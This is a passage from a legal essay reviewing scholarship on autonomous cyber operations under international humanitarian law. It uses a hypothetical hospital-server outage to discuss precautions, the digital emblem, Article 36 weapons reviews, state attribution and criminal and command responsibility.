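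If the operation was an attack, the more detailed duties in Article 57(2) also apply. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means that minimise civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if that harm would be excessive. Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that these rules prescribe an analysis without requiring a human to perform it. States have never agreed that a person must select each target, and he expects that machines may eventually do the analysis at least as well as people. The ICRC disagrees, holding that the rules require the people who plan, decide upon and carry out attacks to make judgments in context, and that any AI system must leave them able to do so.

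Jensen borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof, who studies military targeting. A fighter pilot in bad weather cannot see the target and relies on a targeting cell that has already reviewed it, on the aircraft's computer and on the weapon's guidance system. The pilot conducts no legal analysis, and nobody thinks the strike unlawful for that reason. The example shows that many people share responsibility for precautions. It is weaker support for leaving people out, because humans had examined that particular target before the pilot took off, whereas no one had examined the server in B.

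Jensen also insists that a state may not field a system that cannot apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and cancellation. A therefore could not rely on his position to defend itself if its software had no means of discovering that a hospital depended on the server.

Margulies's chapter concentrates on how such software fails. It can be brittle, so that a small change in the input greatly changes the output. It can be biased, and its reasoning can be impossible to explain, while the people who supervise it tend to trust it too much. He proposes four safeguards:

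- **Reconnaissance:** the state maps an adversary's networks beforehand, since there will be no time during an incident.
- **Coordination:** the state has several models or sensors check one another. Margulies cites the Boeing 737 Max, where a faulty reading from a single sensor contributed to two fatal crashes.
- **Repair:** where feasible, the state supplies a patch for collateral damage.
- **Review:** independent reviewers establish why the software erred, and its designers then act on the findings.

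A second system might well have caught the false trace, and earlier mapping might have revealed the hospital. Margulies would apply these duties in peacetime too. He would give a state that fulfils them some leeway over the scale of its countermeasures, but this would not excuse A for choosing the wrong country. He acknowledges that parts of the scheme describe what the law should become, and that repair departs furthest from present law.

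Reconnaissance is the most troubling of the four. Margulies considers espionage a duty where feasible, and in one example he would require a state to plant autonomous malware in a rival's government networks in advance. A government that shares France's view of sovereignty would consider this precaution a violation of its sovereignty. If every state did this, each would also keep finding foreign malware in its systems and could not reliably tell whether it was there to make a future response more precise or to begin an attack.

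None of these safeguards helps if the software cannot assess what it has found. Stuxnet could recognise one specific kind of controller on an isolated network. On the internet, soldiers and civilians often share equipment, and a target's status depends on context. Where software cannot assess that context, the duty to take precautions may require commanders to keep it out of such networks or to keep a person involved. Jensen could accept this, because his argument depends on software that can do the analysis.

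So the dispute is largely about what software can do, and some of the evidence is out of date. Stroppa wrote that nobody could encode qualitative assessments and human judgment in a program. Today's AI agents do not depend on such encoding. That does not mean they judge reliably enough to decide whether a hospital's server may be disabled, and the weaknesses Margulies lists are still good reasons for caution.

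### Precautions by the defender

B also had duties. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires a party to protect civilians under its control against the effects of enemy operations, for example by keeping military objectives away from populated areas. Simon McKenzie and Eve Massingham of the Queensland group apply it to computer networks. In the summary of their 2021 article, *Taking care against the computer*, they favour a wide reading under which the defender must prepare for military operations generally, not only for attacks with direct physical consequences.

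In the server case, the outage was probably not an attack under Rule 92, so a narrow reading of Article 58 would not oblige B to prepare for it. McKenzie and Massingham reason that an enemy can disable a computer system without harming the hardware, and that the purpose of Article 58 is to keep bad consequences away from civilians. Their reading serves that purpose better, and B's preparations would not depend on the unresolved argument about what an attack is.

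The simplest measure they recommend is to run military and civilian communications on entirely separate networks, which would make an algorithm more likely to recognise a valid target. They concede that complete separation is often impossible because armed forces and civilians use the same cables, systems and radio frequencies. They therefore ask states to identify what they can safely isolate. If B's army had been using the server, moving the hospital's bookings elsewhere would have been an obvious first step. B's failure to do so would not release A from its own duties.

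They also propose "digital markings", which would let hostile code detect protected infrastructure, much as a pilot recognises a red cross on a hospital roof. An ICRC-led project is developing a similar marking, the digital emblem, for the digital assets of medical units. After a 2022 report on possible designs, the project team chose one called the Authentic Digital Emblem, which participants tested in the CCDCOE's Crossed Swords exercise in 2025. The project has since moved towards real-world testing and adoption. Attacking forces must be able to check for the emblem without revealing themselves, because otherwise they will not check. Hospitals must be able to switch it off when it would endanger them.

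Liivoja is more hopeful about new law on the emblem than on the meaning of "attack". States could adopt the emblem through a new protocol or by using the simplified procedure for amending a technical annex to Additional Protocol I. The change would add no new protection, and states did something comparable when they adopted the red crystal as an additional physical emblem.

He warns, however, that the emblem will cover less than its supporters may assume. Only medical personnel and units that humanitarian law recognises as such may display it, which excludes some medical facilities, many humanitarian organisations and much of the world's health data. Explaining this limit could reduce support for the project, but leaving it unexplained would lead to disappointment later. If the hospital in B qualified, A could have built its software to check for the emblem before disabling the server. A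 private clinic without that recognition could not have displayed the emblem.

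## Legal review before use and responsibility afterwards

If people control autonomous software mainly by what they do before it runs, lawyers must also do most of their checking beforehand. No legal adviser could have intervened between the false trace and the outage in State B. Jensen would let software take precautions in attack, but only if it undergoes rigorous weapons reviews that continue for as long as the system keeps learning.

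Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which had 174 parties when the 2021 book appeared, requires a party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether the law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article does not define those terms or prescribe a procedure, so each state decides what to review and how. Alec Tattersall and Damian Copeland, who wrote the book's chapter on legal review, could name only two parties, the United Kingdom and Australia, that had publicly included cyber capabilities in their reviews. The United States, which is not a party, had also publicly included them.

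### When software is a weapon

A weapon is, roughly, an instrument designed or used to cause damage or harm. Means of warfare include weapons as well as the platforms and equipment that make an attack possible, and methods of warfare are the ways armed forces use these means. Software fits these definitions badly because it seldom does the harm itself. Stuxnet's payload, for example, only sent a command that changed the speed of some centrifuges.

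Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argued in 2019 that a cyber capability cannot be a weapon or a means of warfare, because it gives instructions to a computer and the computer's response does the damage. In their view, using one can still be a method of warfare. Rule 103 of Schmitt's own *Tallinn Manual 2.0* had treated cyber weapons as means of warfare.

This matters because states usually review methods only in general terms, as tactics, without examining each tool. Rule 110 of the Manual requires every state to ensure that the cyber *means* of warfare it acquires or uses comply with the law of armed conflict. The Tallinn experts derived this duty from custom, so it would also bind states outside the Protocol, though Tattersall and Copeland note that its existence is disputed. Under Biller and Schmitt's classification, a state outside the Protocol could build another Stuxnet without having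 to review it, which defeats the purpose of reviewing weapons. Tattersall and Copeland don't resolve the dispute, but assume that any software expected to cause damage or harm in armed conflict needs a full review.

Even on that approach, State A might never have reviewed its defensive software. The software switches a server off temporarily without damaging anything, and Tattersall and Copeland compare tools that only restrict a computer's functions to a radio jammer. They also say that a state need not review something it does not intend to use in armed conflict. A team that acquired the software for peacetime network defence could reasonably conclude that Article 36 did not apply, and the software would still be running when a war began.

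### Reviewing the weapon and reviewing its use

A reviewer normally asks whether a weapon is lawful in its "normal or expected use" and leaves commanders to judge each attack. The reviewer of a rifle, for example, assumes that soldiers will aim it lawfully. Tattersall and Copeland call this an "instrument" review and give two reasons why it is not enough for autonomous software.

When a state builds software for a single operation, its normal use and the planned operation are nearly the same thing. The reviewer of a program like Stuxnet would study how it spreads, how it recognises its target and what its payload does, and would also need the specifications of the controllers at the plant. Software that finds or selects targets also carries out part of the judgment that a commander would otherwise make at the time, so the reviewer can no longer presume lawful use. Tattersall and Copeland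 therefore add a "use" review, which examines whether the software can apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in each combat function it will perform. This review does not settle whether a particular attack is lawful, since that depends on circumstances nobody knows yet.

Software built for one operation needs a narrower review, but it rarely sends back a record of how it performed, so the evidence has to come from tests. A state that wants to use the same code elsewhere probably has to review it again. Changing the target or the payload requires another review, but replacing the exploit (the code that uses a flaw to get into a system) may not if the target and the effect stay the same.

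This helps explain the editors' worry about proactive defensive software. Stuxnet's reviewers, if there were any, had a particular plant to study, while A's reviewers would have had only a description, perhaps "the source of an intrusion", and no list of the machines that might match it. Tattersall and Copeland require at a minimum that people can predict or limit the software's effects. Nobody can predict what an unknown server does for its owners, so A's lawyers would have had to rely on limiting the effects. A review may clear software conditionally, so they could have allowed it to block traffic at the edge of A's own network but required a person's approval before it disabled anything abroad.

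### Testing and repeated review

For evidence, Tattersall and Copeland adapt a testing procedure that Copeland and Luke Reynoldson proposed in 2017 for weapons with artificial intelligence:

1. Reviewers check how the code represents the legal rules and, where relevant, what data the developers used for training.
2. Testers run the software on an isolated replica of the target.
3. They move it to a cyber range, which simulates the surrounding networks, and vary the conditions.
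4. For important targets, they connect the range to a scale model of the physical equipment.
5. They try out parts of the software in a live environment, probably without the component that does the damage.

Software that fails one step goes back to an earlier one. A state may finish the review after the third step if the results are good enough, since live tests are often impossible or unwise.

Tattersall and Copeland expect states to turn legal thresholds into numbers, such as 98 or 99 per cent certainty that an object is a military objective. They would set the figure above the legal minimum, at least for now. A percentage is useful to an engineer, but it is less reassuring when software acts often, because a program that is right 99 times in 100 will still pick about ten wrong targets in a thousand. An error rate measured on a cyber range may also not hold against an intruder who routes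 traffic through a hospital's server to mislead the trace. Proportionality is harder still. Tattersall and Copeland say that no algorithm could assess it as people do, although existing tools already estimate collateral damage.

Software that adapts can change so much that its legal review no longer covers it. Tattersall and Copeland recommend that reviewers state in every review whether another will be necessary, what would trigger it and who would conduct it. They expect the process to be closer to continuous monitoring than to issuing a single certificate.

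Even that arrangement would be hard to apply to the AI agents of 2026. A user can give an agent a new target in one sentence, and under Tattersall and Copeland's approach a new target calls for further legal analysis. No legal office could keep up if every instruction restarted that analysis. It would be more realistic to review the agent's access and permissions, and to repeat the review whenever those or the underlying model changes.

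### The Queensland group's later work on review

Copeland returned to the subject with Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders in a 2022 article, *The utility of weapons reviews in addressing concerns raised by autonomous weapon systems*. Liivoja and several colleagues then wrote the reports of expert meetings in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024. He also co-wrote a report on submissions to the UN group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems.

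The titles of all these works refer to "autonomous weapon systems", a term that can include software. But the University of Queensland files the 2022 article and the first meeting report under autonomous weapons, not under cyber operations. Its list of the group's research, which runs to 2024, has no later title that applies legal review specifically to cyber capabilities. The meetings continued in 2025, but Tattersall and Copeland's chapter is still the source to consult for a method designed for cyber capabilities.

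### The state that used the software

Haataja's chapter in the 2021 book deals with attribution, without which A would not be responsible to B for any breach. He concludes that autonomy hardly affects attribution. He relies on the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, which the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* largely follows. Under both, lawyers look at who used the software and how those people are connected to the state.

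A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces and other organs even when they exceed their orders, as long as they act in an official capacity. Haataja cites the *Caire* case, in which members of the Mexican forces tried to extort money from a French boarding-house keeper, took him to their barracks and later killed him. Mexico was responsible because they had used their uniforms and barracks. An officer on duty who starts defensive software is clearly acting in an official capacity, whatever the software then does.

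Hiring a company would not necessarily free A from responsibility. In an example from the Tallinn experts, a state legally empowers a company to defend government networks, but only by passive measures. If the company hacks back anyway, the state is still responsible, because hacking back was incidental to the defence. Similarly, if a contractor ran A's software under such a power, A would be responsible for the outage.

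A private group with no such power is a more difficult case. The state is responsible if the group acts on its instructions or under its direction or control. For control, the International Court of Justice requires "effective control" of the particular operation. Haataja argues that a state can exercise this control in advance, through the group, when the group programs and deploys the software. But the Tallinn experts said that effective control includes the ability to order that activities already under way be stopped. A state can order the group to stop, but the group may be unable to reach software inside a closed network.

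Haataja also argues that software cannot act outside its programming, so whatever it does serves its mission. This is doubtful for a trained agent, whose code does not specify its next step. His conclusion is safer where the state gave instructions than where attribution depends entirely on control, because acts incidental to instructions may still be attributable to the state.

Haataja then considers whether a state could distance itself from the results of its software by making the software a separate legal person. A committee of the European Parliament suggested in 2016 that robots could be made "electronic persons". He thinks this would fail because the software's factual relationship with the state is what matters, whatever its status in domestic law.

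B still has the problem of proving that A did it. Haataja answers that this is difficult in every cyber operation, which is true as a matter of law, but in practice autonomy may make it somewhat harder. Investigators use the infrastructure behind an operation as a clue to who carried it out, and software that never contacts its operators leaves less infrastructure to find.

A's responsibility to B does not determine who is accountable within A. In her chapter, Ashley Deeks asks whether autonomy in cyber operations will undercut democratic accountability. A legislature that learns of the outage months later needs to know who authorised the software and on what terms. A legal review could provide that information, but only if the government lets someone outside the armed forces see the review.

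### The person who started it

In peacetime the outage could not be a war crime. Suppose A and B are at war and the outage counts as an attack. Abhimanyu George Jain examines how the International Criminal Court would deal with attacks on civilians or civilian objects through such software. Under the court's Rome Statute, the crime is "intentionally directing" such an attack, and the usual mental requirement is intent and knowledge. A soldier who uses the software to hit civilians meets that requirement, while one with no reason to doubt the software is not to blame. Jain focuses on a soldier who suspects that the software may go wrong and uses it anyway. Recklessness and negligence don't satisfy the statute, and lawyers call the result a "responsibility gap". The same gap exists when a person makes the final decision but relies carelessly on a target that software has suggested.

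Jain thinks that courts can narrow the gap by inferring intent from the circumstances. A person who stabs someone in the stomach can be found to have meant to kill without a confession. International judges likewise infer intent from the weapon, the victims and the absence of any military target nearby. If a reasonable commander in the soldier's position must have known that civilians would be hit, a court may presume that the soldier knew and intended it, unless the defence rebuts the presumption. "Must have known" is a much stricter test than "should have known", so the presumption covers only the worst cases. The court is likely to take those cases anyway, because it concentrates on grave and usually large-scale crimes.

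Jain is similarly relaxed about proving who launched the attack. He argues that proof beyond reasonable doubt is less exacting in practice than lawyers pretend, and cites research in which American juries often convicted at a perceived probability of guilt between 50 and 75 per cent. The research describes how courts behave, but it is a poor reason for confidence in them, and Jain says he does not endorse the practice.

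The officer who started A's software did not know about the hospital. Jain suggests that a missing or defective review could help to show what a soldier must have known, but it would more naturally show what the soldier *should* have known, which is not enough. A completed review that warned of frequent false traces to hospitals would be far stronger evidence, but a six-hour outage would probably still not be grave enough for the court.

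For the cases that remain, Jain would turn to the responsibility of the warring party, which can breach humanitarian law by making an unreasonable error. Negligence is enough, and the standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial. He also thinks this is fairer, because bad training, flawed development or a mistaken reading of the law may involve dozens of people, none of whom did anything that deserves a criminal conviction. His example is the American strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's Kosovo campaign. The committee that reviewed the campaign traced the error to an inadequate targeting process and did not think the pilots or senior leaders should face charges. Jain's argument about blame is persuasive, but B would still have to get redress from A, and he concedes that states are hard to hold to humanitarian law.

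### The commander

Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias propose another way to hold careless commanders liable, by treating the software itself as a subordinate under Article 28 of the Rome Statute. That article makes military commanders liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them. Negligence is therefore enough for liability.

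Buchan and Tsagourias argue that software, like a soldier, works within a system of command. A commander can give it orders, monitor it, change its instructions and withdraw it. Legal responsibility depends on the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, and a commander can repress software by patching it or taking it out of service. They accept that this ability may be missing if the software acts too fast or sits in a sealed network, as Stuxnet did. But a reasonable commander might not send software into such a network without testing it. Following the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, they also argue that commanders cannot plead that the technology was too complicated for them. A programmer who shares effective control may be liable as a commander too.

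The obvious objection is that a program, unlike a subordinate, cannot understand a duty or fear a court martial. Buchan and Tsagourias can fairly reply that the commander's power over the software justifies the commander's duty, and the analogy works reasonably well on that point.

Command responsibility also requires that the subordinate commit a crime, which is much harder to apply to software. Buchan and Tsagourias suggest that software can have the necessary mental state because it can register circumstances and predict consequences, but they prefer to read "crime" as only the wrongful act, such as attacking a civilian network, without the guilty mind. They point out that commanders must step in before a crime is complete, and argue that a commander remains liable when a mentally impaired subordinate kills civilians. They also see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's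 own neglect of duty, as the Yugoslavia tribunal did, although the wording of Article 28 makes commanders responsible for the crimes themselves.

Intent is part of what makes this particular act a crime. A soldier who hits a hospital by honest and reasonable mistake has committed no war crime, so the soldier's commander is not liable for failing to prevent one. If the act alone were enough when software makes the same mistake, the commander would be more exposed to liability for using software than for using a soldier. Requiring that the commander should have known reduces this difference but does not remove it. Legislators could instead create a separate offence of negligently deploying such software, which would punish the same neglect without calling a program a subordinate.

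In the server case, Buchan and Tsagourias would ask what A's commander could have known and done. If earlier tests had shown false traces and the commander ignored them, their theory might apply, provided the outage counted as an attack. Suppose instead that a monitoring screen identified the hospital after ten minutes and the commander chose to leave its server off for the rest of the six hours. A prosecutor could then rely on the commander's own knowledge and decision, without needing the theory.
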